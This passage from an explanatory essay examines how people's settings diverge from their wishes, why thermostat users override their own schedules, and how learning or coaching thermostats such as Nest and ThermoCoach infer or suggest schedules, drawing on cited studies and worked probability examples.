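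Researchers can also mistake an unusual preference for an error. In a later survey of 447 people, participants did not always object to patterns that automatic checking tools flag as undesirable. Participants also wrote policies for a smart home. More than 90% wrote an appropriate policy in some scenarios and nobody did in others, so an average across scenarios would mostly reflect which ones the researchers had picked.

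*Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (Anik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary use by examining the difficulties people have with automations in Home Assistant, a popular platform. Its catalogue of difficulties doesn't provide an error rate, which would also require a count of the automations that work and a record of what each owner wanted.

### Errors per person, per setting and per task

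The studies count different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable:

| Source | What it compares | Counted per | Share with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madejski and colleagues | Wish and visibility | Person (65) | 100% had at least one |
| Madejski and colleagues | Wish and visibility | Subject and audience (3,120) | 38% contained at least one |
| Liu and colleagues | Wish and setting | Random photo (907) | 63% |
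| Liu and colleagues | Wish and setting | Photo with a non-default setting (768) | 61% |
| Netter and colleagues | Wish and visibility | Item and viewer (8,505) | 25% |
| Netter and colleagues | Wish and visibility | Person (68) | An estimated 64% or more had an item that was too visible |
| Lowens and colleagues | Belief and setting | Person (195) | 100% had at least one |
| Lowens and colleagues | Belief and setting | Setting (18 per person) | 32% |
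| Survey of 447 people | Assigned goal and written policy | Task | From under 10% to 100% |

A low error rate per setting can produce a high rate per person. If someone has 20 settings and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. So 64% of people would have at least one error:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

This result depends on the errors being independent. A 5% error rate across 20 settings means an average of one wrong setting per person. If everybody has exactly one, 100% of people have an error. If one person in 20 gets every setting wrong and the rest get them all right, only 5% do. The error rate per setting doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

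For the same reason, the finding that every participant had at least one mistake is less dramatic than it sounds. Almost everyone will have a mistake somewhere if a study checks enough settings, and Madejski and colleagues checked 48 cells per student. Even if each cell had only a 10% chance of containing a mistake, independently of the others, more than 99% of students would have had at least one.

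The students were willing to correct roughly 290 mistakes, or about 9% of all the cells. If those mistakes had been spread independently among the students, about 99% of them would have had at least one they wanted to correct. In fact 58% did, and the other 42% said they would leave all of their mistakes alone.

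## Why people override their own schedules

The students in the Facebook study planned to leave most of their incorrect settings unchanged. Thermostat users adjust theirs constantly, so a household often schedules one temperature for the evening and then asks for another when the evening comes. Either the scheduled temperature or the later one could be a mistake, but sometimes neither is.

### The California experiments

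Brandon, Clapp and colleagues recorded how people used smart thermostats in the randomised trial that cast doubt on the savings promised for the devices. Their working paper, *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022, revised 2024), reports two experiments with 1,385 volunteer households in northern and central California. Recruiters found the households at places such as malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. All owned their homes and had central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. The software company Opower and the manufacturer Honeywell offered a random half of the households a free smart thermostat with professional installation, and the other half kept their existing thermostats.

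Brandon and colleagues compared all the households that were offered a thermostat with all those that were not, because households that accept a new thermostat may differ from those that decline it. They then attributed the difference to the homes where the thermostat was installed. Installation succeeded in 73% of the homes that received the offer, so if the offer changed average gas use by 1%, for example, the thermostat must have changed it by about 1.4% in the homes that had one.

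Brandon and colleagues estimated from 18 months of meter readings that the thermostat reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%. Neither effect was statistically significant. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago gives possible increases of 2.3% and 4.2%, which are larger than the revised estimates. For gas, the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2% less use to 6% more, which excludes the 4.0% saving that engineers had predicted for these homes. For electricity, the interval runs from roughly 4% less to 4% more, which includes the predicted saving of 1.3%, although Brandon and colleagues write that they can reject that saving with their most detailed model.

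Studies of older programmable thermostats had also found little or no saving, but for this trial the researchers had detailed logs of behaviour in 372 households, covering nearly four million events between July 2012 and January 2013. Almost everyone programmed the device, at least half of them on the day it was installed. They scheduled an average of about 3.7 setpoints a day, and the median settings were in line with official advice to heat to 68°F and cool to 78°F. They also overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, and most overrides used more energy than the schedule would have. Brandon and colleagues conclude that people undo the savings in their schedules when they are "uncomfortable in the moment".

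The design of the experiment may explain part of this pattern. The average scheduled heating setpoint was about 64°F, which gave users more reason to turn the heating up than down. The app also asked users who made an energy-saving override whether to make it permanent. As users agreed, their schedules would come to use less energy, and the overrides left in the logs would mostly be ones that increased energy use.

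### Comparing efficient and inefficient users

To see whether behaviour explained the missing savings, Brandon and colleagues divided the northern Californian households by how they used the thermostat. Those that scheduled more setpoints than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. These figures are close to what manufacturers advertise, but they do not show that the other households could have saved as much by scheduling more.

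The comparison cannot show this, as Brandon and colleagues warn, because the households sorted themselves into these groups after getting the thermostat. Suppose some families in both halves of the experiment had just resolved to cut their bills. Those with the new thermostat would probably schedule a lot of setpoints. Those in the control group would also use less gas, but nobody could identify them, so the researchers would be comparing determined savers with a mixture of savers and everyone else. Offering the thermostat at random makes the two whole groups comparable, but not a self-selected part of one group and the whole of the other.

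In the paper, households that received the offer but do not appear in the logs used about 12% more gas than the control group, after adjusting for each home's usual consumption. These households include 143 that never got the thermostat, so the device can hardly explain most of the difference.

The evidence that overrides wiped out the savings is also weaker than it seems. Households that made fewer overrides than the median did not use significantly less gas than the control group. The 10% of households that made the most overrides used about 32% more gas than the control group, but the top 25% as a whole used no more. If every override added a little to gas use, one would expect use to rise more steadily with the number of overrides.

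Other researchers have found fewer overrides. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, studied data donated by owners of ecobee thermostats. In about 1,400 homes whose owners reported living alone, people changed the temperature by hand 0.9 times a day, and a little over 40% of these changes saved energy. Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, report about one override every two days. The Californian figure appears to count only days when the heating or cooling was running, which may explain part of the gap.

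### Five possible reasons

An override shows that somebody wanted a different temperature at that moment, but not why. At least five explanations are plausible, and they place the mistake in different places:

| Explanation | What would support it | Where the mistake lies |
|---|---|---|
| The user misjudged how a temperature would feel | Overrides in the same direction at the same time of day, until the user changes the schedule | The schedule |
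| The user gives in to brief discomfort | Later regret, or a wish for a thermostat that is harder to override | The override |
| The household's circumstances changed | Irregular overrides on unusual days | Neither |
| Another occupant wants a different temperature | Fewer overrides by people who live alone | It depends on whose wishes count |
| The schedule is a default that the user plans to correct | Frequent overrides at varying times by people who like their schedule | Neither |

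### Predicting how a temperature will feel

People have to choose a schedule before they feel its effects. Someone who programs the bedroom temperature after a hot dinner must imagine getting out of bed at six in the morning. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argue in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* that people know in which direction their tastes will change but consistently underestimate how much. People's forecasts therefore lean towards what they want now.

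In the simplest version of their model, a number α between 0 and 1 measures the strength of this projection bias:

Predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the current state.

Suppose that, on a chilly morning, someone values a 62°F bedroom at 2 and a 68°F bedroom at 4, after allowing for the cost of heating. On the warm evening when they program the thermostat, the same temperatures appeal to them at 8 and 3. If α is 0.5, they predict these values for the morning:

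62°F: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5

68°F: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5

Some users schedule their thermostat for 62°F and then override it at six in the morning. They have mis-specified their preference, because without projection bias they would have scheduled 68°F.

Loewenstein and colleagues draw on evidence from outside heating. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), office workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some made the choice right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. Delivery was also due at one of these two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar:

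| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose when hungry** | 78% | 42% |
| **Chose after lunch** | 56% | 26% |

Among workers who had just eaten, 26% chose an unhealthy snack for after lunch and 56% chose one for an afternoon when they would be hungry, so they expected hunger to change what they wanted. But 78% of workers who were already hungry chose an unhealthy snack for the same time of day. The workers who had eaten underestimated the effect of hunger even though they had felt it on many afternoons, so someone who has lived through years of cold mornings may still be bad at choosing a heating schedule.

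The ecobee data suggest that people misjudge their comfort when they set temperatures by hand as well as when they schedule them. In single-person homes, more than half of the manual changes replaced a temperature the user had also set by hand. Kane and Sharma report that 52% of users typically followed a manual change with exactly one more, and suggest that these users could not estimate what would make them comfortable.

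Projection bias could produce this pattern too. Someone who comes in from the snow may feel so cold that they set the thermostat to 74°F for the evening, then turn it down half an hour later. In that case the override was based on a bad forecast of what they would want, and the schedule may have been fine. Someone who believes in the valve theory might do the same thing on purpose, to heat the house faster, and thermostat data alone can't distinguish the two cases.

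### Giving in to discomfort

A person may turn up the heating when the room feels cold, even while knowing that the schedule they chose is right. But there is little evidence that weak self-control causes such overrides, because thermostat logs do not show whether people later regret them. A person who overrides a thrifty schedule may be giving in to temptation, or may have decided that a warm evening is worth the money.

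An experiment in Ontario provides some evidence against the temptation explanation. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, encouraged a random selection of ecobee owners to turn on a feature that reduced air conditioning on summer afternoons, when electricity was most expensive. The feature could raise a setpoint by one to four degrees, depending on the owner's settings. Users could easily override it but seldom did, although it saved each household only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. Before they did override it, the gap between the actual and preferred temperatures grew quickly. This suggests that they were responding to real discomfort and could tolerate a small amount of it.

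However, most of them had little temptation to resist. The gap increased by an average of only 0.20 to 0.25 degrees during the expensive hours, and about two-thirds of households had no increase in discomfort, mainly because people were out during the day. A test of self-control would need colder or hotter rooms, and researchers would have to ask people afterwards whether they were glad they had pressed the button.

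### Unusual days and other people

Unusual days cause some overrides, as they did in the *PreHeat* homes. Kane and Sharma found that manual changes peaked on weekday mornings, and that changes made then often lasted six to twelve hours. They suggest that some came from people spending the day at home. An interviewee in *Genie* (2016), a study of office thermostats, used the thermostat only at weekends, when they believed the building's central system was off. That schedule was the building's, but people who work irregular hours may override their own for the same reason.

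If a schedule were wrong, one would expect its owner to override it repeatedly in similar conditions. Brent Huchuk looked for such a pattern in smart-thermostat data, hoping to predict overrides. In *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (ASHRAE Journal, 2021), he says he was surprised by how much the conditions varied and how few overrides most thermostats had. The overrides also affected energy use less than people often assume. Their rarity and varied conditions fit unusual days better than a schedule that is wrong every evening, although a regular pattern would be hard to detect with so few overrides per thermostat.

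People who simulate buildings often assume that cold or heat causes overrides. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulation tool for managing energy in groups of buildings, interprets overrides as generally driven by discomfort. In a Quebec study of such overrides, Kaspar and colleagues kept only the homes where people were at least somewhat more likely to raise the setpoint when the room was colder. Just 119 of 701 homes qualified. For the more typical of the two groups they found among these homes, their model estimates that in the mornings and evenings there is a 2% chance that somebody will turn the heating up within the next hour when the room is at 21°C, and a 15% chance at 19°C.

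The other 582 homes had a weaker link between temperature and overrides, or none. Kaspar and colleagues mention habit, saving energy and inefficient use as other possible motives. A person might raise the setpoint in summer to switch off the air conditioning before going out. Discomfort could still be a common motive even though few homes qualified. Overrides are infrequent, and a working thermostat keeps the room at nearly the same temperature, so the correlation would often be weak even if every override came from someone who felt cold.

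The Californian logs do not show who made each override, so some may have come from a spouse or child who never agreed to the schedule. But disagreement cannot explain every override, because people who live alone also change the temperature nearly once a day. In Kane and Sharma's data, half of the people living alone who turned the temperature up by 2°F did so within 28 minutes of the previous change, compared with 30 minutes for all households. These figures measure how quickly people act, not how often, so disagreements could still add overrides in larger households, or prevent some, as the Columbus diaries suggest.

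### A schedule that its owner plans to override

Suppose that a household gets home at 17:00 on half of all days and at 20:00 on the other half, and cannot predict which. Heating the empty house for three hours costs it 3, counting both the money and the waste. Coming home to a cold house and turning on the heating costs it 1 in discomfort and bother. It could schedule the heating for the earlier time, or schedule it for the later time and override the schedule whenever it gets home early:

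| Plan | Cost when home at 17:00 | Cost when home at 20:00 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule heat for 17:00 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Schedule heat for 20:00 and override on early days | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The later schedule is better. The household will use less gas with the later schedule than with the 17:00 schedule, even though it will override the later one on half of all days and would never need to override the 17:00 one. Every override will use more energy than the later schedule would have, so an energy study could wrongly count the overrides as the household undoing its own savings.

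The same plan can be best even if the household overrides it on most days. Let p be the chance of getting home early. The average loss is p × 1 with the later schedule and (1 − p) × 3 with the earlier one, so the later schedule is better whenever p is below 3/4. For a household that gets home early on 70% of days, the average loss is 0.7 with the later schedule and 0.9 with the earlier one. That household should schedule the heating for 20:00 and expect to override it seven days in ten.

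With a smart thermostat, someone can turn on the heating by phone on the way home, so the penalty for a cold arrival might be only 0.25. The later schedule would then be better unless the household got home early on more than 12 days in 13. Remote control should therefore lead to more overrides, even among people who never make a mistake. Opower designed its app for this kind of use, letting people switch to a thriftier setting when they left home and back when they returned.

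Brandon and colleagues found a few households that seem to have followed such a plan. They scheduled about 55°F in the morning, which in effect turned the heating off, and overrode it at different times each afternoon or evening. The researchers note that this fits people who leave at a fixed time but return at varying times. These households account for most of the very large overrides, but there were too few of them to explain the average of 1.7 overrides a day. The plan also doesn't explain why people who have been at home for an hour adjust the temperature a second time.

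The example complicates the idea of a user's shortfall, which compares schedules as if nobody adjusted them from day to day. By that standard, the 20:00 schedule could well be a mistake, since it leaves people in a cold house for three hours on half of all days. When overriding a schedule is so easy, it makes more sense to judge the schedule together with the corrections its owner intends to make.

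### Whether to trust the schedule or the override

A schedule is closer to a stated preference, and an override is closer to a revealed one. The distinction is not sharp, because setting a schedule is also a choice with consequences, and an override is also an instruction to the system.

Stated and revealed preferences can both differ from an informed preference, which is what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to consider them. The husband who told his wife that turning the heat down at night wastes fuel had a stated preference for a constant temperature, and his thermostat setting would have revealed the same preference. If he cared mainly about the bill, his informed preference was probably for a cooler house at night.

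Informed preferences are hard to use as a standard because nobody can observe them directly. Anyone who estimates them for someone else can easily substitute their own priorities. An electricity company might decide that a well-informed customer would choose 64°F, when the customer knows what 70°F costs and is happy to pay. Some of the relevant knowledge also comes only from experience, which can change the preference itself. A person may have to sleep in a cold bedroom for a week to find out whether they like it, and they may get used to the cold during that week.

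Users may also have no settled preference to discover. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* found that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them. As users chose their setpoints, the Californian app showed them what similar households had chosen and rated their choices for efficiency. A family with no view about its night-time temperature might have picked 62°F because the app rated it well, and formed a real preference only when it overrode that setting at two in the morning.

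A schedule may also be a poor guide because nobody has thought about it for years. Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How*, studied 1,263 Californian homes with ecobee thermostats between 2017 and 2025. The largest group, 63.4% of the homes, used only the factory modes "Home", "Sleep" and "Away", with little difference in temperature between them. The group's setpoints did not drift over the nine years, even during the pandemic. Méndez and colleagues think these households set up the thermostat when they got it and never went back. That is likely true of many of them, but individual changes could cancel out in a stable group average. Households can also use only the factory modes and still care about their settings. Another 40 homes used only those modes, but in winter they typically lowered the heating from about 65°F to 60°F for sleep and 58°F when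 they were out.

Like a schedule, a user's behaviour, including an override, can be a misleading guide to what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach.

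Their model describes a person scrolling through an online feed as two selves, one impulsive and one forward-looking. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the person automatically goes on to the next item. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. That self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it is interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. If the person uses the feed at all, the averages are:

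Benefit to the forward-looking self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Number of items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1, and that a company makes one of two changes to its feed:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the person's interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Appeals more to impulse | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |

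Both changes double the number of items viewed, but one doubles the benefit and the other halves it. A company that only measures how long people stay can't tell which change it has made. If p rises to 0.8, the person views six items and gets no benefit. Above 0.8, they stop using the feed, even though their sessions had been getting longer.

Counting overrides raises the same problem. Frequent overrides could mean that a household's schedule is too cold, or that its members keep giving in to an impulse they would rather resist. A thermostat that learned from every override would treat both cases alike. But impulse probably matters less in heating than in scrolling, because the person in the model continues without making any decision, whereas someone who overrides a thermostat has to walk over to it or open an app.

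The model also does not show that the forward-looking self is right. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they favor it by treating its preferences as the person's "actual" ones. This is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling. It is less convincing for someone in a cold bedroom, who was warm when making the plan and may have underestimated the cold because of projection bias.

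Favouring the override is also a problem, because an override reflects one moment. Whoever made it may have been a guest, may have just come in from the snow, or may believe that a higher setting heats the house faster. Even a sound override may apply only to that evening. If the household that returns at 17:00 or 20:00 moved its schedule to 17:00 after a week of early returns, its average cost would rise from 0.5 to 1.5.

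Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether people who stay longer are also more satisfied, and using the results to decide how far to trust the behaviour. People who override their heating schedules could similarly be asked the next day whether they were glad they had changed the temperature and whether they would want the same change every day. Someone answering in a warm kitchen may underestimate how cold the bedroom felt. Still, the answers could distinguish between households that regret their overrides, those that want a new schedule, and those that are content to keep their schedule and go on overriding it.

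## Thermostats that learn or suggest a schedule

A household can write its own thermostat schedule, let the thermostat infer one from what people do, or choose from a few that the thermostat proposes. To write a schedule, people have to predict when they will be home, guess what temperatures will feel comfortable, and work the interface. A thermostat that infers the schedule spares them all of this, but it has little evidence except their overrides, which are ambiguous. If the thermostat proposes schedules, people don't have to draft one but still decide which to use.

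### What the original Nest learned from

The Nest Learning Thermostat went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable model cost $30 to $40. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes it as the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature began with an empty schedule and recorded which temperatures people chose and when. After about a week it produced a schedule, then kept adjusting it as people made changes. A separate feature, Auto-Away, switched the thermostat to an economical temperature the user had picked in advance if a motion sensor in the wall unit detected no movement for about two hours. Users could edit the schedule or turn off either feature.

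Nest Labs' white paper *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) explains why the thermostat starts with an empty schedule. In early trials, the thermostat turned the heating down to temperatures that people had never chosen, and they disliked it. When it started with a default schedule, people over-corrected and ended up with schedules that wasted more energy than if they had started with an empty one. Nest concluded that Auto-Schedule should use only temperatures that the customer had selected.

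Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households between February and September 2012, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most people liked the Nest, largely because of its display and phone app. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of changing the setting. Participants were more divided about the learning. Nine thought the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight thought it learned badly. Many of those nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Ordinary buyers might divide differently, since 18 of the 19 main users were men and most were affluent technology enthusiasts.

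One man was content with his Nest in February but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, and the family turned the temperature down for her. The Nest added the lower temperature to its regular schedule. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he complained. Another participant called the Nest "arrogant" because it did not stay at the 75°F they had asked for that evening. A thermostat that responded faster might have pleased this participant, but it would have added the daughter's temperature to the schedule even sooner.

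Auto-Away could also be wrong in a different way, about whether anybody was home. The thermostat failed to detect one man who was working at home, and the house warmed to about 80°F. He turned the feature off, and a week later found that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy because Auto-Away failed to start when they went out.

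Some people changed their behaviour to suit the algorithm. One man spent the first week playing with the dial and found that the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and then made no more than three changes a day. He was now adjusting the temperature partly to train the thermostat, so his changes reflected less directly what he wanted at the time. Another man wrote the schedule himself so that the Nest would not learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low.

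Many participants checked and corrected the learned schedule, but they did not keep this up. In *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) went back to nine of the households after they had owned a Nest for 12 to 21 months. People were paying less attention to the thermostat and had settled into habits that missed opportunities to save energy. They were therefore less likely to correct a wrong inference in the second year than in the first month.

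### A visit or a new habit

Suppose that 20% of manual changes are lasting, meaning that the person wants the new temperature at that time every day, and the rest are one-offs. Suppose also that people repeat a lasting change the next day with a probability of 0.9, and a one-off with a probability of 0.1. These figures are invented, but any thermostat that learns from behaviour must rely on assumptions like these.

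When somebody makes a change, the probability that it is lasting starts at 20%. If they make the same change the next day, Bayes' rule raises it:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

A repeat on the following day raises it again:

0.2 × 0.9² / (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1²) = 0.162 / 0.170 ≈ 95%.

How long the thermostat should wait before changing the schedule depends on which mistake is worse. If an unwanted change bothers the household four times as much as a missed one, the thermostat should act only when p, the probability that the household wants the change, is above 80%, because only then is p > 4(1 − p). It should therefore wait for two repeats and change the schedule after the third day.

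This works well for telling a new habit from a whim, but a daughter who stays for a week produces the same repeats as a new habit. Suppose that 5% of changes come from visits like hers, during which the change also recurs with a probability of 0.9, and that one-offs make up the other 75%:

| Reason for the change | At first | After one repeat | After two repeats | After six repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
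| New habit | 20% | 60% | 77% | 80% |
| Visit | 5% | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| One-off | 75% | 25% | 4% | Almost 0% |

A week of identical behaviour rules out a whim, but a habit is still exactly four times as likely as a visit, so the probability of a habit never gets above 80%. A thermostat with the threshold above would therefore never change the schedule, even for the many households that do have a new habit. One with a lower threshold would sometimes adopt the visitor's temperature. To do better, a thermostat would need information about why the family turned the temperature down, or at least how long they want it lower.

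The mistake can also outlast the visit. Once the lower temperature is in the schedule, nobody has to touch the dial, so the thermostat gets no further evidence. The version of Auto-Schedule that Nest Labs released in 2014 counted a lack of adjustments as a sign of satisfaction. When the daughter leaves, the family has to turn the temperature back up, and a thermostat that waits for two repeats will need three days of corrections before it changes the schedule. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a review of 541 studies, that automated control can produce results that are inappropriate or hard to correct when the preferences it infers do not match the household's situation.

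An ordinary programmable thermostat has separate commands for "tonight" and "every night", though people sometimes pick the wrong one. The Nest took both kinds of instruction from the same turn of the dial, which made it easier to use but left it without the information it needed to tell them apart. Yang and Newman suggest recovering some of that information through "exception flagging", in which the user marks an unusual change and the system leaves it out of its learning. They acknowledge that people may not realise at the time that a change is exceptional, and that it is unclear when to ask them afterwards. The family with the visiting daughter did know that their change was exceptional, so a single button to flag it would have been enough for them.

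Better algorithms can still help with the habits that do show up in behaviour. Nest Labs tested the 2014 version of its Auto-Schedule feature for six weeks in late summer. It told all the participants that they were getting the new version but gave half of them the old one. People with the new version adjusted the temperature 30.7 times on average, compared with 33.3 for the others, and edited the schedule 1.2 times instead of 1.7. The white paper doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error. Even if the improvement is real, people with the better algorithm still adjusted the temperature about three times every four days. That is less than half the rate in the California experiments, but it suggests that many adjustments respond to things a schedule cannot anticipate.

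The same trial suggests that asking people whether they like a learning thermostat can give misleading answers. Of the participants who had the new algorithm, 46% said they preferred it to the old one, but so did 36% of those who had the old algorithm under the new name.

### Teaching a thermostat about prices

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) reports a four-week trial of a version of exception flagging in 30 British homes in early 2015. The researchers simulated an energy price that changed every half hour, between 5 and 35 pence. They gave each household a £100 budget, deducted its heating costs, and let it keep the rest. There were three types of thermostat, each used by ten households.

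With the manual thermostat, people used sliders to choose a temperature for each price level. The other two thermostats learned these temperatures from people's adjustments. The "direct" version treated each button press as noisy evidence of the temperature someone wanted and heated to its revised estimate, so it could take several presses to raise the setting by half a degree. The "indirect" version held the requested temperature for an hour, then returned to its learned setting. All three had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour, and the two learning versions did not learn from its use.

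The algorithm used only the price and the chosen temperature. Someone who turned up the heating on a chilly evening when energy was cheap was therefore teaching it to heat the house whenever energy was cheap, even at three in the morning. Some participants, mostly users of the indirect version, thought it was learning the time of day instead. Like people who think of a thermostat as a valve, they misunderstood what their instructions would do, but their mistake affected future settings as well as the current one.

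Only two people in the 26 households that Alan and colleagues interviewed complained about the temperatures the thermostat learned. One came home to an overheated house and guessed that the thermostat had learned the wrong response to the price. The other wanted cooler nights regardless of the energy price. Everyone was happy in principle for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf. The researchers found no significant differences in how the three groups used their thermostats or how much they saved, but with ten households in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference.

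A button for flagging exceptions works only if users and designers agree on what an exception is. People used the boost button for cold mornings, as the researchers had intended, but some also pressed it when the price fell. "Yes, put the heating on, boost it!" one woman recalled thinking when she saw the price at 5 pence. The algorithm was meant to learn that she wanted extra heat at low prices, but she expressed this with the one button it ignored.

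### Four schedules in an email

ThermoCoach, a system from the universities of Virginia and Michigan, makes suggestions and leaves the decision to the household. Kamin Whitehouse, who led the project, told Mather (2015), in *Researchers aim for smarter people, not smarter thermostats*, that the team wanted to make smarter people instead of a smarter thermostat. Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues (2016), in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, describe how it works:

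1. Motion sensors and Bluetooth tags record when people are at home. In the trial this took six weeks.
2. The system estimates how likely the home is to be occupied at each time of day.
3. It builds three new schedules. They keep the household's usual temperatures but add setbacks when the home tends to be empty, and they differ in how long the setbacks last.
4. It emails these to the household beside the current schedule, with a predicted saving of 5%, 7% or 10% and a prediction about comfort, which will "barely change", "may decrease slightly" or "will decrease".
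5. Someone in the household activates a schedule with one click, edits it first, or does nothing. On the editing page, the estimated saving changes with the schedule.

The researchers tested ThermoCoach for 12 weeks in the summer of 2014 in homes around Charlottesville, Virginia. All the homes received a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, another used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, and the third programmed it by hand until August, when ThermoCoach emailed them schedule suggestions. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the manual group and 12.4% more than the automated group. Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a suggestion.

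*ThermoCoach* (Pisharoty, 2014), a master's thesis on the same trial, gives the number of homes as 39 and reports similar results for energy costs. Compared with programmable thermostats, ThermoCoach's schedules cut costs by 5% and the Nest's raised them by 7%. More than half of ThermoCoach's advantage over the Nest therefore came from the Nest raising costs.

Mather calls the saving over manual programming significant, but neither her article nor Yang and colleagues' summary of the results gives a margin of error. A rough calculation suggests that it was wide. Suppose that a home's use of cooling typically varies by 15% for reasons unrelated to its schedule, such as holidays or guests. With 13 homes in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be:

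2 × 15 × √(2/13) ≈ 12 percentage points.

On that assumption, the 4.7% could easily be due to chance, and the 12.4% would be a borderline result. The ThermoCoach trial also compared automation with a Nest that people had programmed themselves, so it doesn't show that a Nest wastes energy compared with whatever it replaces. In a pilot in homes with heat pumps, Energy Trust of Oregon, a non-profit that funds energy-saving programmes, compared 177 homes that got a Nest with 299 similar homes and estimated that the Nest saved 4.7% of annual electricity use, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7.5%.

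The evidence that the suggestions changed people's schedules is much better. Before the email, 15 of the 36 households that Yang and colleagues interviewed kept a single temperature at all times. All six of these in the ThermoCoach group added setbacks, and none of the other nine did. If the suggestions had made no difference, the chance of the six changes falling on exactly those six households would have been about 1 in 5,000.

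The interviews indicate why. Jim, one of the interviewees, had grown up believing that a constant temperature was the most efficient, a common mistake in Pritoni and colleagues' survey. The suggested schedules contradicted this, so he tried the mildest one. Amy had been cooling her bedroom to 75°F all night. When she saw a schedule that let it warm to 79°F in the small hours, she realised that she probably wouldn't notice the difference. Without the suggestions, Jim and Amy would probably not have thought of these schedules, let alone entered them. Steven accepted the most economical schedule but edited it to stay between 76°F and 78°F, because he still suspected that a setback would use more energy.

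### Suggestions that save energy but don't fit

Every new schedule ThermoCoach proposed used less energy than the current one. This suits a household that has been cooling an empty house, but not one that has been putting up with uncomfortable evenings to save money and would pay for a cooler bedroom. People could edit a suggestion to make the house cooler, but nothing in the email would have prompted them to. The savings in the trial came partly from this choice of options. If the system had instead offered three schedules that were more comfortable, some households would probably have accepted them and used more energy, and might have been better off.

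The five homes that adopted nothing had different reasons. Some already kept the house at 80°F to save energy and thought 88°F was absurd. Laura rejected a daytime setting of 87°F because she had rabbits, and Emma refused a warmer bedroom because she was already having hot flashes. Two people were too busy, and one of them didn't remember the email. In an energy study, all five would count as missed savings, although refusing was the better choice for Laura and Emma.

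Accepting a suggested schedule also does not show that it fits the household. Four households edited theirs before activating it, for instance to protect a fish tank. Two others revised theirs after finding it too warm, one because the wife came home to a hot house and the other because the fish looked unhappy. But Liz never looked closely at the schedule she had accepted, which let the house warm to 83°F. She saw that temperature on the thermostat several times and turned it down each time, but she did not think to check the schedule until the final interview. In another home the activation failed, and the household believed for about two months that it was using the most economical schedule when it was still on its old one.

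Liz herself suggested that if she kept overriding the schedule, the system could send another email pointing this out and offering a more comfortable alternative. This would combine inference with proposals, since her overrides would prompt a question without changing the schedule. The family with the visiting daughter could have answered such a question by saying she was leaving on Sunday.

ThermoCoach also inferred what people found comfortable from their existing temperatures, which can be mistaken too. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi also report a separate diary study of people with conventional thermostats, in which one woman forgot to turn the heating up from 64°F to her usual 70°F. She noticed only after her husband had complained of the cold two days in a row, and concluded that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they think. In *Reef*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2017)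 explore a coaching thermostat that would recommend temperatures as well as times.

### Small changes that people accept and forget

The most widely used form of automatic adjustment makes a household's existing schedule slightly more economical. Nest's version, Seasonal Savings, displays an invitation on the thermostat and, if somebody accepts, changes the schedule over about three weeks. Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* describes changes of a fraction of a degree each day, adding up to about 2°F, with the biggest adjustments usually coming while people are asleep or out.

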